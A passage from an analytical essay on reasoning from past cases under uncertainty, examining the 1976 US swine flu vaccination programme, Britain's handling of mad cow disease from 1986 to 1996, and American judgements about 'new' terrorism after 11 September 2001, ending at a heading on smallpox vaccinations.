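The last step in the argument was the link to 1918, when influenza killed about 500,000 Americans and some 20 million people worldwide, many of them healthy young adults. Antibodies in survivors tied the swine virus to that pandemic, and genetic work in 1999 confirmed the connection. This was the best-supported part of the argument, but it did not show that the new virus would be as deadly, and no laboratory test could measure that. Viruses of the same type had been mild in the 1920s, twelve of the thirteen Fort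 Dix patients had recovered, and doctors now had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many people in 1918. According to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had been far less devastating. Nobody at CDC knew of a reason to expect a pandemic as severe as that of 1918, but they could not rule one out.

The specialists treated the virus as a continuation of past pandemics. They estimated how often pandemics occur from very few cases and imagined the consequences by analogy with 1918, the worst case on record.

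### How a small chance became a certainty

CDC's advisory committee on immunization met on 10 March under David Sencer, the agency's director. In *Sencer Decides*, their chapter on the meeting, Neustadt and Fineberg report that most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20%. None mentioned a number, because they saw such figures as personal judgement, not science. Some may have put the same figure on the chance that a pandemic, if it came, would be severe. If both chances were 2%, the chance of another 1918 was 1 in 2,500.

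Three days later Sencer completed a memorandum for his superiors. He described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu, and among his "Facts" he listed the virus's relation to the pandemic that had killed 450,000 Americans and the recurrence of severe epidemics about every ten years. On 15 March he briefed David Mathews, Califano's predecessor as Secretary. Mathews asked how likely a pandemic was, and an official answered, "Unknown." Mathews took this to mean the chance was above zero, which he thought was enough to justify acting if there was time. That same morning he wrote to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He had apparently doubled the deaths of 1918 because the population had doubled.

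Reuel Stallones, a dean of public health on the advisory committee, later explained its reasoning with a table of four cells. A government programme protected the public's health whether or not a pandemic came, while having no programme caused avoidable harm only if one did. The table left out the cost of preparing, and without that cost, any probability above zero is enough to justify a programme under the forecasters' rule. Mathews had reached the same position without the table.

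Better estimates were available soon afterwards. In an anonymous poll in April and May, after the President had announced the programme, fifteen scientists and epidemiologists put the chance of further outbreaks at 10%. They also thought that an epidemic would be more like those of 1957 and 1968 than that of 1918.

### One deadline for two decisions

Manufacturers grew influenza vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs. In March they had just finished the Victoria vaccine for the next winter and were about to slaughter the roosters, after which they could not have resumed production for several months. The government therefore had to order a swine flu vaccine within about two weeks or go without one in the autumn.

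Injecting people had no such deadline, since the first doses would not be ready until summer. Sencer still combined manufacture, planning, injection and monitoring in one proposal and called the situation "go or no go". He recommended that the government buy vaccine for everyone and aim to immunize 213 million people in three months, at an estimated cost of $134 million, including $100 million for the vaccine.

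He had reasons not to hold the vaccine in reserve. The vaccine took two weeks to produce immunity, but influenza could make people ill within days and spread through a city in two weeks, and air travel would then carry it around the country. His staff concluded that it would be too late to start vaccinating once a second outbreak appeared. A colleague also warned him that if people died, officials would be seen as having made the vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator".

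Others in Washington thought of separating the two decisions. James Cavanaugh, a White House aide, asked about ordering the vaccine first and deciding later how to distribute it, but someone in the health department told him the virus would spread too fast for that. Vice President Rockefeller suggested asking the Pentagon how to inoculate the country in two to four weeks, but nobody followed up. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, saw no point in making the President decide twice. One adviser told Ford he could not win politically, because he would look foolish if no pandemic came and inadequate if one did. Ford accepted the whole proposal and later told Neustadt and Fineberg, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

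### Alexander's question

Russell Alexander, a professor of public health at the University of Washington, was the committee member most inclined to wait. He thought doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies. A *New York Times* reporter at the meeting remembered him asking at what point in the preparations and the spread of the disease the government should switch from preparing to immunize everyone to stockpiling the vaccine. Nobody answered. Alexander spoke so mildly that other members hardly remembered the exchange, and Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not pursue it.

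Neustadt and Fineberg restate the question to ask what evidence, about which things, would make officials change course, and what they would do instead. Neustadt and the historian Ernest May later made this question part of a general method for using past cases. Answering it would have forced the committee to judge the virus's spread and severity separately. A member who expected a mild pandemic and one who thought a pandemic unlikely but deadly could both vote for the programme without discovering that they disagreed, although a mild pandemic might not have justified vaccinating everybody.

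The committee would also have had to say what it might learn in the coming months. By 7 April, when the World Health Organization's consultants met, nobody had found further spread anywhere. Rumours that month from a British experiment on volunteers suggested mild to moderate symptoms, and an editorial in *Nature* urged caution about immunization until the situation was clearer. During the summer, when it was winter in the Southern Hemisphere, officials watched for swine flu abroad and heard only of occasional cases among farmers in the American Midwest. But nobody had agreed beforehand how to interpret such evidence. In July and August Ford's advisers still told him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, as they had in March, so he had no grounds to reconsider.

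In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg list other assumptions that officials never examined, including three that proved wrong: that one dose per person would be enough, that manufacturers would need no legal protection and that publicity would be favourable.

### What happened

In the first trials a single dose did not immunize children. The manufacturers then refused to release the vaccine unless the government protected them against lawsuits. Congress passed the necessary law in a week in August, after a mysterious respiratory illness had killed people who attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. (The illness, now called Legionnaires' disease, had nothing to do with influenza.)

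Vaccination began on 1 October. Shortly afterwards, three elderly people died after being vaccinated at the same clinic. The deaths made headlines, although investigators found no causal link. Clinics and doctors still vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks, twice as many as in any earlier influenza season.

CDC's surveillance system for side effects then found cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is usually temporary but can kill. In four states that had investigated thoroughly, vaccinated people developed it about seven times as often as others. The estimate was rough, since the ratio ranged from 1.3 in Colorado to 36 in Alabama. On 16 December the government suspended the programme, and mass vaccination never resumed. CDC's *Guillain-Barre Syndrome* (1976), published eight days later, reports 99 cases among vaccinated people, six of them fatal.

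A nationwide search later found 1,098 patients who had fallen ill with Guillain-Barré syndrome between October and January, of whom 532 had recently had the swine flu vaccine. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) puts the extra risk for adults at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations. At that rate, vaccinating 40 million people would mean nearly 400 extra cases. Neustadt and Fineberg estimated one death per two million vaccinations, or about twenty deaths.

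The financial cost was modest at first. CDC reported spending about $103 million, but Ahart (1977) of the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, warned Congress in *The Swine Flu Program* that the total might go far beyond the $135 million it had approved. By December 1978, according to the GAO, the government had paid eleven claims for damages, worth about $36,600. People had filed another 3,329 claims for a total of nearly $3.2 billion, most of which were still pending.

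The damage to trust is harder to measure. A television network's science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists regarded as above suspicion, and that it had now lost that reputation. In February 1977 Califano dismissed Sencer. Doctors, journalists and members of Congress came to call the programme a fiasco, but Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was probably small, though nobody had good information on it. Decades later, the Immunization Safety Review committee noted in its review of influenza vaccines that doctors and the public had wondered since 1976 whether each year's vaccine could cause Guillain-Barré syndrome.

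### The officials' defence

Thirty years later Sencer and Donald Millar, who had run the programme with him, defended it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. They put the programme's cost at $137 million and the potential cost of a pandemic at "inestimable but astronomical". If the virus had spread, they argue, the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed the small risk of paralysis. They concede that the decision to begin vaccinating on the basis of the Fort Dix outbreak deserves serious debate.

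Part of their account is hard to accept. They write that CDC had deliberately underemphasised 1918 and that someone on Mathews's staff brought up that pandemic in a memo to the White House. Mathews's office certainly exaggerated the threat, but Sencer had cited the pandemic's 450,000 deaths in his own memorandum, and CDC had mentioned 1918 at its press conference in February.

Their argument about timing is stronger. In 1918 an early outbreak at an army camp in the spring came months before the widespread ones in late summer, so a quiet spring in 1976 was weak evidence that the danger had passed. Kilbourne adds that influenza normally fades in summer and returns in winter. There was also reason to worry about speed, because in 1968 the American epidemic was over before virologists had recognised the new virus as a shift.

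But in 1968 nobody had a vaccine in stock. Sceptical state health officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that if swine flu had reappeared, they could have planned and vaccinated within two months, because a visible outbreak would have made everyone move faster. Two months would still have been too slow against a virus that crossed a city in two weeks, so a stockpile might have saved far fewer people than vaccination in advance. The Fort Dix virus probably spread more slowly than that. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (Krause, 2006) cites a later calculation that each infected person passed it on to 1.1 or 1.2 others, too few for a major epidemic. *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza* also gives 1.2, even in crowded barracks. Officials did not have these estimates in 1976.

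Krause, who directed the government's infectious disease institute at the time and supported the programme, calls the outbreak a false alarm and the response a useful fire drill. He later faced the opposite accusation, that he had responded too slowly to AIDS.

### A bad decision or a bad result

Ordering the vaccine was sensible, even though the pandemic never came. It cost about $100 million, and without an order by the deadline, the country would have had no protection in the autumn.

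Officials were wrong to commit in March to injecting everybody, even given what they knew then. The vaccine would take months to make, so waiting would have ruled out few options, and winter in the southern hemisphere would bring more evidence. They could have planned the clinics while factories made the vaccine, then decided in September whether to inject people. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest an automatic trigger for injections, such as a second outbreak of a given size, which would also have protected the programme from political interference. They wrote in hindsight, but Alexander had raised the point before anyone knew the outcome.

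It is less clear whether the government was right to start vaccinating in October. If vaccinating 40 million people in advance causes about twenty deaths and the chance of a pandemic is 10%, then on deaths alone it is justified if it would save more than 200 lives in a pandemic compared with waiting for an outbreak, which is a low bar. If eight months without any spread had cut the chance to 0.1%, it would have had to save more than 20,000. Nobody in the government had estimated how far the chance had fallen, and the officials did not yet know about the paralysis. They could have foreseen that the most likely outcome was no pandemic at all, in which case any side effect, and any illness that merely followed an injection, would count against CDC.

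## Mad cow disease, 1986–1996: a new disease read as an old one in sheep

Ten years after Fort Dix, British officials also had to judge a new infection by one they already knew. The Americans had feared a repeat of 1918, but the British compared mad cow disease to a sheep disease that had apparently never harmed people.

In November 1986 government vets recognised a new illness in cattle. The animals became nervous and unsteady and eventually could not stand, and their brains were full of microscopic holes. Scientists named the disease bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), and newspapers called it mad cow disease. It belongs to a small group of brain diseases, the transmissible spongiform encephalopathies, that are always fatal. The group includes Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), the best known in people, and scrapie, a sheep disease that has been present in Britain for more than 200 years.

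Most scientists now think these diseases spread through misfolded proteins, called prions, which make healthy proteins misfold too. Prions withstand temperatures that kill ordinary microbes. An animal can be infected for years before it looks ill, and in the 1980s no test could reliably detect the infection in a live cow.

### The argument from sheep

John Wilesmith, an epidemiologist at the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, traced the disease to cattle feed containing meal that rendering plants made from the remains of sheep, cattle and other animals. He concluded that this meal had carried scrapie from sheep to cattle. Officials treated BSE as a continuation of scrapie and reasoned that beef from cattle with BSE was probably safe, because people had eaten sheep with scrapie for two centuries without apparent harm.

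Parts of this argument had good support. The damage in the cows' brains closely resembled the damage from scrapie, and investigators soon confirmed that feed was spreading the disease. The long experience of eating mutton was also evidence, though CJD is rare and takes years to appear, so a few cases caused by sheep could have gone unnoticed. In the mid-1970s the US Department of Agriculture had decided to keep sheep exposed to scrapie out of human and animal food, partly because it worried about a link with CJD.

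Nobody had direct evidence that scrapie had started the epidemic. BSE could also have arisen spontaneously in a cow whose remains then went into feed. An obvious experiment was to feed scrapie-infected material to cattle and see whether they developed BSE. The science policy researchers van Zwanenberg and Millstone report in *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000* that this experiment did not start until 1996.

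The weakest step was the assumption that scrapie would still be harmless to people after passing through cattle. Kimberlin, Cole and Walker (1987), in *Temporary and permanent modifications to a single strain of mouse scrapie*, had just published evidence against taking this for granted. They passed one strain of scrapie from mice into rats or hamsters, and then back into mice. The strain that had passed through rats was indistinguishable from the original, but passage through hamsters had permanently given it very different properties. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone infer that nobody could predict which species a strain would infect once it had jumped to a new host. The experiment used only rodents, so it could not establish that BSE was dangerous to people, but it showed that the safety record of sheep scrapie might not hold for the disease in cattle, even if Wilesmith was right about where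 BSE came from.

Suppose an official in 1988 was 80% sure that BSE came from sheep, and 75% sure that scrapie would stay harmless to people after passing through cattle. The reassuring argument then had only a 60% chance of being right. If it was wrong, and BSE then had a 10% chance of being able to infect people, the overall risk was 4%, and most people in Britain ate beef.

The comparison with scrapie could also be alarming. In May 1988 a meeting that included senior government advisers concluded that BSE might be transmissible to people "by analogy" with scrapie and CJD, since both diseases could pass from one animal to another. Officials mostly used the reassuring parts of the comparison. They later exempted calves under six months old from the controls on offal, which made sense only if cows did not infect their calves. Yet ewes were known to pass scrapie to their lambs.

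### Twenty months without controls

Senior officials knew the argument had gaps. Early in 1988 one of them told colleagues that there was no evidence that people could catch BSE, "but we cannot say there is no risk". Yet the ministry took no regulatory action for the first 20 months. During the first half of 1987 it restricted information about the disease even within the state veterinary service. The chief vet had warned his minister that publicity might produce "hysterical demands" for drastic measures and lead other countries to refuse British cattle.

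In this period, farmers sold most visibly ill cattle for human food. In February 1988 officials recommended that the government destroy such animals and compensate the farmers, arguing privately that ministers would be held responsible if BSE turned out to infect people. John MacGregor, the Agriculture Minister, refused. He wanted to know where the offsetting savings would come from, and he thought the measure would hurt exports. He also saw that sugar beet growers were using the same argument to demand compensation for a crop disease.

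Van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimate that compensation for the roughly 1,200 cases recorded by mid-1988 would have cost about £1.5 million. At a 4% risk, that is worth spending if it would prevent a loss of £37.5 million, which is less than 1% of the £4.2 billion the government later expected to spend on BSE between 1996 and 2001. But MacGregor was also weighing the export trade, worth far more than £1.5 million. If destroying sick cows had ended that trade, the same calculation would have favoured not acting. He overestimated this danger. The government began destroying sick cattle later in 1988, and Britain was still exporting beef worth £700 million a year in 1996.

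The ministry told the government's Chief Medical Officer about BSE only in March 1988, 17 months after learning of the disease. Agriculture ministers needed his support for their decision to leave sick cattle in the food supply. He insisted on a committee of outside experts instead.

### Southwood's "remote" risk

Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, chaired the committee. At its first meeting, on 20 June 1988, members insisted that sick cattle should no longer go into food and that farmers should receive compensation. The same day, the ministry announced a ban on feeding the remains of cattle and sheep to other ruminants, which began on 18 July.

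The committee published its report in February 1989. According to a ministerial answer to Parliament on 10 March (Hansard, 1989), the committee concluded that the risk to people appeared "remote", that scrapie had been present for over 200 years with no evidence of transmission to man, and that cattle would probably prove to be a "dead end host", an animal that does not pass the infection on. The answer also included the committee's warning that the implications would be serious if this assessment was wrong.

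On 4 April, according to Hansard, an opposition member asked about the danger from cattle that were incubating BSE but did not yet look ill. Donald Thompson, a junior agriculture minister, answered only that the report had found it "most unlikely" that BSE would have any implications for human health, leaving out the committee's warning about the possible loss.

The committee had contributed to the problem with its cautious proposals. It did not recommend keeping the brains of apparently healthy cattle out of food, even though some of these animals were bound to be infected. Southwood explained in 1996 that he and his colleagues had thought such a ban "a no-goer" because the ministry already considered their proposals revolutionary. Readers of the report could easily have taken this omission for a scientific judgement that brains were safe. In private, Southwood was more worried about other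 products. Farmers Weekly's *Government adviser saw BSE risk to humans in 1989* (1998) reports that on 5 July 1989 he wrote to a fellow expert about a "moderately high" risk from injections of cattle serum, which manufacturers used in vaccines and other medicines until 1991.

### A precaution that few people believed in

According to Hansard, MacGregor told the Commons in June 1989 that the government had acted on all the committee's recommendations and would go further "as a matter of extreme prudence". From November, slaughterhouses had to keep cattle brains, spinal cords and certain other organs out of human food. The pet food and meat products industries had already told the ministry they would stop using these organs, and van Zwanenberg and Millstone think ministers did not want the companies to act before the government did.

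The ban came roughly 17 months after Southwood's committee first met. In that time, by one estimate, people ate 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway through the incubation period. The ban also covered only the parts that were easiest to remove and worth the least. Lymph nodes and peripheral nerves were almost certainly infectious too, but butchers had no practical way to cut them out.

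Ministers said publicly that science did not require the ban, so slaughterhouse workers and inspectors had little reason to take it seriously. A representative of the inspectors later called it "a bit of window dressing". Compliance depended almost entirely on people believing that the ban mattered, because removing a spinal cord completely is tedious and neither the worker nor the customer can see whether a trace of infection remains. When officers made unannounced visits to slaughterhouses in 1995, they found 48% of them breaking the rules.

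The controls on feed had a similar weakness. The ministry considered banning the meal from all animal feed but banned it only for ruminants, because pigs and poultry ate most of it and the rendering industry would have lost its main market. Pig and poultry feed went on contaminating cattle feed for about six years, which greatly prolonged the epidemic. British exports of the meal to the rest of the European Community also doubled, from about 12,500 tonnes in 1988 to 25,000 in 1989. The European Commission asked Britain to stop the exports that summer, and the government refused.

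### "Perfectly safe"

In May 1990 the government's new Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee warned that it would not be justified to state categorically that there was no risk to people. On 7 June the Agriculture Minister, John Gummer, told the Commons that there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe".

This claim made the ministry reluctant to introduce further precautions, because each one would have suggested that beef had not been safe before. In September 1989, while planning the offal ban, officials discussed mechanically recovered meat, the scraps that machines strip from bones, which can contain pieces of nerve tissue. They recognised the possible danger and agreed not to raise it. In 1990 environmental health officers asked for slaughterhouses to cut the meat from a cow's head before opening the skull, so that brain tissue would not touch it.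 Ministers favoured the change, which would have been cheap and simple, but civil servants talked them out of it, arguing that people would then demand controls on spinal cords, and after that on nerves and lymph nodes.

Evidence that BSE differed from scrapie began to arrive in the same year. Domestic cats, which do not catch scrapie, caught BSE from food. These cases did not show that people could catch BSE, but they contradicted the assumptions that it would infect only the species that scrapie did and that cattle were a dead-end host. The ministry gradually tightened its rules after this but kept its public position. As in 1976, nobody had agreed in advance what evidence would lead officials to change course.

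The reassuring belief also discouraged research that might have corrected it. A survey of apparently healthy cattle in slaughterhouses would have shown how many infected animals people were eating, and laboratories could have done one fairly cheaply. The only survey of this kind took place in 1999, on cattle that were already barred from human food. The ministry also kept the Public Health Laboratory Service, which normally tracked new infections, out of BSE policy. According to the Welsh chief medical officer, this was because involving the service would have looked like admitting a possible risk to people.

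### The announcement of 20 March 1996

In 1995 doctors began to find an unusual form of CJD in patients much younger than usual for the disease. On 20 March 1996 Stephen Dorrell, the Health Secretary, told the Commons of ten such cases and said the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the offal ban. The following week the European Union banned exports of British beef. Later studies strengthened the link by showing that the new form, now called variant CJD, matched BSE and differed from both scrapie and ordinary CJD.

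The government had made no contingency plan for this discovery. Over the next year the value of the market for British beef fell by an estimated 36%. Sales would probably have fallen after any such announcement, but ministers had spent years telling people there was no danger, so the public had little reason to trust them about which beef was safe.

### What the Phillips Inquiry found

In 1998 the new Labour government set up a public inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, which reported in October 2000. By then more than 80 people had died or were dying of variant CJD, and more than 170,000 cattle had died of BSE or been destroyed. The inquiry accepted that recycling infected cattle through feed had caused the epidemic, but it rejected the scrapie theory of its origin. Connor (2000), in *Inquiry rejects outright belief that disease is 'sheep scrapie in cattle'*, reports Phillips's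 view that BSE was "a new, and more potent disease". Van Zwanenberg and Millstone regard the origin as still unclear.

The inquiry gave Wilesmith great credit for identifying the feed so quickly. The Independent reports that it judged his explanation of why the feed was infectious "reasonable, but wrong", and regretted that his explanation had given "unwarranted reassurance". This is fair to Wilesmith, who had to explain a new disease with little evidence, but too generous to the officials who used his theory, because they could have accepted his account of where BSE came from and still doubted that it was harmless.

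The Phillips inquiry also found that the widespread belief that BSE did not threaten people had made officials less rigorous in carrying out protective measures. It judged the measures sensible but poorly enforced and often late. In a debate on the report recorded in Hansard (2001), Nick Brown, by then the Agriculture Minister, repeated the inquiry's description of the government's approach to public information, whose object "was sedation". Officials who thought the risk remote did not trust the public to be equally calm. The inquiry describes their fear that every new piece of evidence would set off a food scare or, worse, a vaccine scare, in a passage that EMFs.info, a website about electric and magnetic fields, reprints as a lesson for its own subject.

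The Phillips inquiry concluded that the ministry had not favoured farmers at the expense of consumers. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone disagree. They argue that the ministry had to both promote the food industry and protect the public, and that it put the industry first. The documents from 1987 and 1988 support them, since MacGregor and the chief vet wrote openly about exports and public spending. The two explanations are harder to separate for later years, because the scrapie theory was both widely believed and convenient. In *'Too secret...too late'*, Southwood called the ministry "too optimistic and too inclined to take a 'soft' line with industry".

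### The case for the defence

Former ministers told the inquiry, with some justification, that their policy had been extremely precautionary. By the end of 1989 the government had banned the suspect feed for cattle, was destroying sick animals and had taken brains and spinal cords out of food, although most officials thought the danger was remote. The feed ban dealt with the main source of the epidemic, and the offal ban protected people for six years before anyone knew that they needed it. Even half-enforced, these controls probably prevented a large amount of exposure. Southwood thought that nobody might ever be certain whether lax enforcement after 1989 had caused any deaths.

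The epidemic in people was also far smaller than many scientists had feared. In 1999 the neurologist John Collinge thought there might be as few as 100 more cases or as many as a million. According to the Edinburgh surveillance unit's official count in *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK* (NCJDRSU, 2025), variant CJD had killed 178 people in Britain by February 2025, 122 of them after 1999. Deaths peaked at 28 in 2000, the last was in 2016, and no known patient was still alive. Further cases remain possible, because these diseases can take decades to appear.

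The low toll does not show that British officials judged the risk well. Nobody in the 1980s knew how much infected meat it took to make a person ill, and if the amount had been smaller, the same decisions could have killed many thousands. Similarly, American officials do not deserve blame just because the pandemic they feared in 1976 never came.

The death toll counts against the most drastic alternative, which was to eradicate BSE in the late 1980s. That would have meant slaughtering almost the entire British herd, at a cost of £12–15 billion. Even if it had prevented all 178 deaths, it would have cost at least £67 million for each death prevented, and it could not have helped people already infected. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone blame the government for rejecting or delaying much cheaper measures, beginning with the £1.5 million that would have kept visibly sick cows out of the food supply.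 They do not argue that it should have slaughtered the herd.

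## Terrorism after 11 September 2001: a threat declared new

British officials kept to the comparison with scrapie for years after evidence against it had begun to appear. American officials, by contrast, quickly concluded after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that experience with earlier terrorists no longer applied. Nineteen men sent by al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's Islamist organisation, had hijacked four airliners and flown two of them into the World Trade Center in New York and a third into the Pentagon. Nearly 3,000 people died. Several analysts had been arguing since the mid-1990s that earlier experience was no longer a guide to terrorism.

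### What the analysts thought was new

Older terrorist groups usually had reasons to limit their killing. The Irish Republican Army (IRA), for example, wanted something that a government could in principle concede, and it needed money and recruits from people whom a massacre would have disgusted. Steven Simon and Daniel Benjamin, who had worked on counterterrorism at the White House, argued in 2000 that low casualties kept such groups eligible for negotiations. A group that kills as an act of worship is not seeking negotiations, so it lacks this reason for restraint. In *The New Terrorism*, Simon (2003) accepts that political interests also drive al-Qaeda, but argues that its members understand those interests in religious terms, which rules out a bargain.

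Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism specialist at the RAND Corporation, considered religion the most important feature of modern terrorism. Spencer's critical review *Questioning the Concept of 'New Terrorism'* (2006) reports the figures behind this view. Hoffman calculated that religious groups carried out a quarter of attacks but caused 60% of the deaths. By another count, two of 64 international terrorist groups were religious in 1980, compared with 25 of 58 in 1995.

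The analysts also thought that the new groups were loose networks whose cells could carry on without their leaders, and that they would seek weapons of mass destruction. Their main example was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and injured thousands of people.

In *Postmodern Terrorism*, Laqueur (1996) expected future terrorists to work alone or in very small groups, and thought some of them would almost certainly use weapons of mass destruction. But Laqueur, a historian, also saw much continuity with earlier terrorism. Anarchists had killed a French president, an Italian king and an American president between 1894 and 1901, and he called it a myth that suicide attacks were a radical new departure.

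### Older groups with the same traits

Duyvesteyn (2004), in *How New Is the New Terrorism?*, found earlier examples of each supposedly new trait. The nineteenth-century anarchists were a network. The IRA was almost entirely Catholic, and the guerrillas who fought the French in Algeria were all Muslims. Al-Qaeda had goals similar to those of nationalists, such as getting American troops out of Saudi Arabia. Duyvesteyn counted only two cases involving weapons of mass destruction, the Tokyo attack and the anthrax letters posted in the United States in late 2001, which are too few to show a trend.

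Spencer adds that Sikh terrorists killed 329 people on an Air India flight in 1985, and that the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka, carried out 168 of the world's 270 suicide attacks between 1980 and 2000. Deaths per attack had been rising since the 1980s, before the new terrorism was supposed to have begun. In *The Debate over 'New' vs. 'Old' Terrorism*, Crenshaw (2007), who had studied terrorism since the early 1970s, judges the new terrorism thesis weak in both logic and evidence.

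Experts had misjudged the novelty of terrorism before. Duyvesteyn recalls that a 1933 encyclopaedia of the social sciences predicted terrorism would soon interest only antiquarians, and that the 1968 edition had no entry for it. By the early 1980s, writers were describing the terrorism of the 1960s and after as a new mode of conflict.

These examples prove that each trait had precedents, but they are much weaker evidence about how common the traits had become. If religious groups kill more people per attack, and their share of all groups rose from 3% to 43% in fifteen years, then an official who planned from the older record would have underestimated the danger despite the precedents. But that would be a trend break, which officials could have handled by planning from the newer figures. Some supporters of the thesis reply that the threat is new because it combines these traits. Duyvesteyn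 answers that this describes al-Qaeda and leaves out the other groups.

The attacks fitted neither side well. Their scale was unprecedented, and the hijackers had nothing to negotiate, as Simon and Benjamin would have expected. But the weapons were hijacked planes, and in 1996 Laqueur had explained that hijackings had become rare because few countries would still let a hijacked plane land. That explanation held only for hijackers who wanted to land. Tucker (2001), in *What's New About the New Terrorism and How Dangerous Is It?*, published that autumn, found that little had changed except that terrorists were somewhat more likely to use unconventional weapons, which the hijackers did not use.

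### The failure of imagination

In its 2004 report on the attacks, the 9/11 Commission found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Several people in the government had imagined aircraft as weapons, so the finding about imagination is easy to misread. In 1995 an accomplice in a plot to bomb airliners told the Philippine police that he had discussed flying a plane into the CIA's headquarters. In 1998 American intelligence received unconfirmed reports of a Libyan plan to crash a plane into the World Trade Center and of another plot to fly a plane full of explosives into an American city. That year Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and headed for Washington. Military planners considered an exercise in which an airliner crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped the idea as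 unrealistic and a distraction from their main scenario, a war in Korea.

In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the things bin Laden might try. They thought it unlikely because it would give him no chance to negotiate the release of imprisoned extremists. They had assumed that he would want what earlier hijackers had wanted, and so judged a new kind of attack by how well it served the old aims.

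The Commission meant that no agency had turned these thoughts into routine work. After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence had developed a method for avoiding surprise, which was to work out how an enemy might attack, decide which signs would reveal the attack, collect intelligence on those signs, and build defences against the worst possibilities. Analysts applied it to al-Qaeda only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where officials expected novelty. Had they applied it to aircraft, they would have seen that the plotters' hardest problem was finding a suicidal pilot who could fly a large jet, and they would have watched the flight schools. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Arizona reported that possible terrorists were taking aviation training. In August agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behaviour at a flight school had aroused suspicion. The head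 of the CIA received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", and nothing followed.

The Commission also found that senior officials were unsure whether al-Qaeda was an especially venomous version of the terrorism they had known for decades or something radically new, and that the government never properly debated the question. Before the attacks, al-Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans. A week before them, Clarke complained to the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, that one school of thought regarded it as a nuisance that killed about twenty Americans every 18 to 24 months. At that rate, al-Qaeda would have needed more than two centuries to kill as many people as it killed on 11 September. Months earlier, a former head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had warned against redefining the job around "catastrophic" terrorism, because most attacks and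 most of their costs were not of that kind. The warning was right about the base rate, but the base rate could not show how bad the worst case might be. Even Clarke, who took the threat most seriously, asked Rice to imagine only hundreds of deaths.

Hindsight makes the missed signs look clearer than they were. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands of reports, and he admitted that his own policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the government had adopted it at once. The 9/11 Commission reported that in March 2001 he was worried about a truck bomb on Pennsylvania Avenue. Still, officials failed to foresee the attacks, partly because they saw the threat as a continuation of earlier terrorism.

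### Reorganised agencies and a wider idea of imminence

According to Crenshaw, some critics of the government's earlier policy concluded from this miss that knowledge of the "old" terrorism was obsolete or even harmful. Simon argued that threatening retaliation could not deter people who held no territory and welcomed being attacked, so the United States would have to rely on defence and, where prudent, on striking first. He also thought al-Qaeda had erased the distinction between foreign and domestic threats, and that the CIA and the FBI would therefore have to work much more closely together.

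In November 2002 Congress merged 22 agencies into a Department of Homeland Security with about 180,000 staff, and two years later it put a single director over the intelligence agencies. Officials presented these changes as a response to a new kind of enemy, but the best argument for them did not depend on novelty. Agencies had failed to share information, and that gap would have helped spies or drug smugglers as well. In January 2000 the CIA followed two of the future hijackers to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and lost them in Bangkok. The State Department had records of their American visas, but nobody alerted the immigration service or the FBI, and the two men landed in Los Angeles on 15 January.

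President Bush's National Security Strategy of September 2002 relied much more on treating the threat as a break with the past. Lawyers had traditionally accepted a first strike only against an imminent threat, which usually meant that an enemy was visibly mobilising its forces. The strategy proposed adapting the concept of imminence to enemies who hide and might use weapons of mass destruction without warning. It accepted action even when the time and place of the attack were uncertain, on the grounds that a greater threat makes inaction riskier.

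The forecasters' rule supports this only if officials also count the cost of acting, and a war can cost more than almost any other precaution. A war can also change the probability of the attacks it is supposed to prevent.

### Iraq

Iraq had nothing to do with the attacks of 11 September, but it had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and obstructed international inspectors, and the administration feared that it would pass such weapons to terrorists. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, an online essay whose writer claims no expertise, stresses that a group of Republicans had been calling for Iraq's government to be removed since 1997, and that the attacks made their case much easier to argue. It also describes Vice President Cheney's alarm at war games in which a smallpox attack on an American city killed millions. Spencer also reads the invasion of March 2003 as partly an attempt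 to keep weapons of mass destruction from the new terrorists.

The thesis that the terrorist threat was new did not require the invasion of Iraq. In 1996 Laqueur had expected even ruthless governments to hesitate before giving weapons of mass destruction to groups they could not fully control. In January 2003, two months before the invasion, Simon criticised Washington for sometimes equating Saddam Hussein with bin Laden, and noted that al-Qaeda had killed more Americans than Iraq had. The argument that al-Qaeda could not be deterred also did not apply to Iraq, which had a territory and a government.

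Officials reasoned from the past in judging whether Iraq still had the weapons. Iraq had previously made and hidden them, and American intelligence had underestimated its programmes before the war of 1991. This time the estimate was too high, and the occupying forces found no stockpiles.

Spencer worries more broadly that the label "new" can help governments rush through restrictive measures without proper debate. He does not test this claim, and he notes that research still had to establish how effective and necessary the measures were.

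### The smallpox vaccinations

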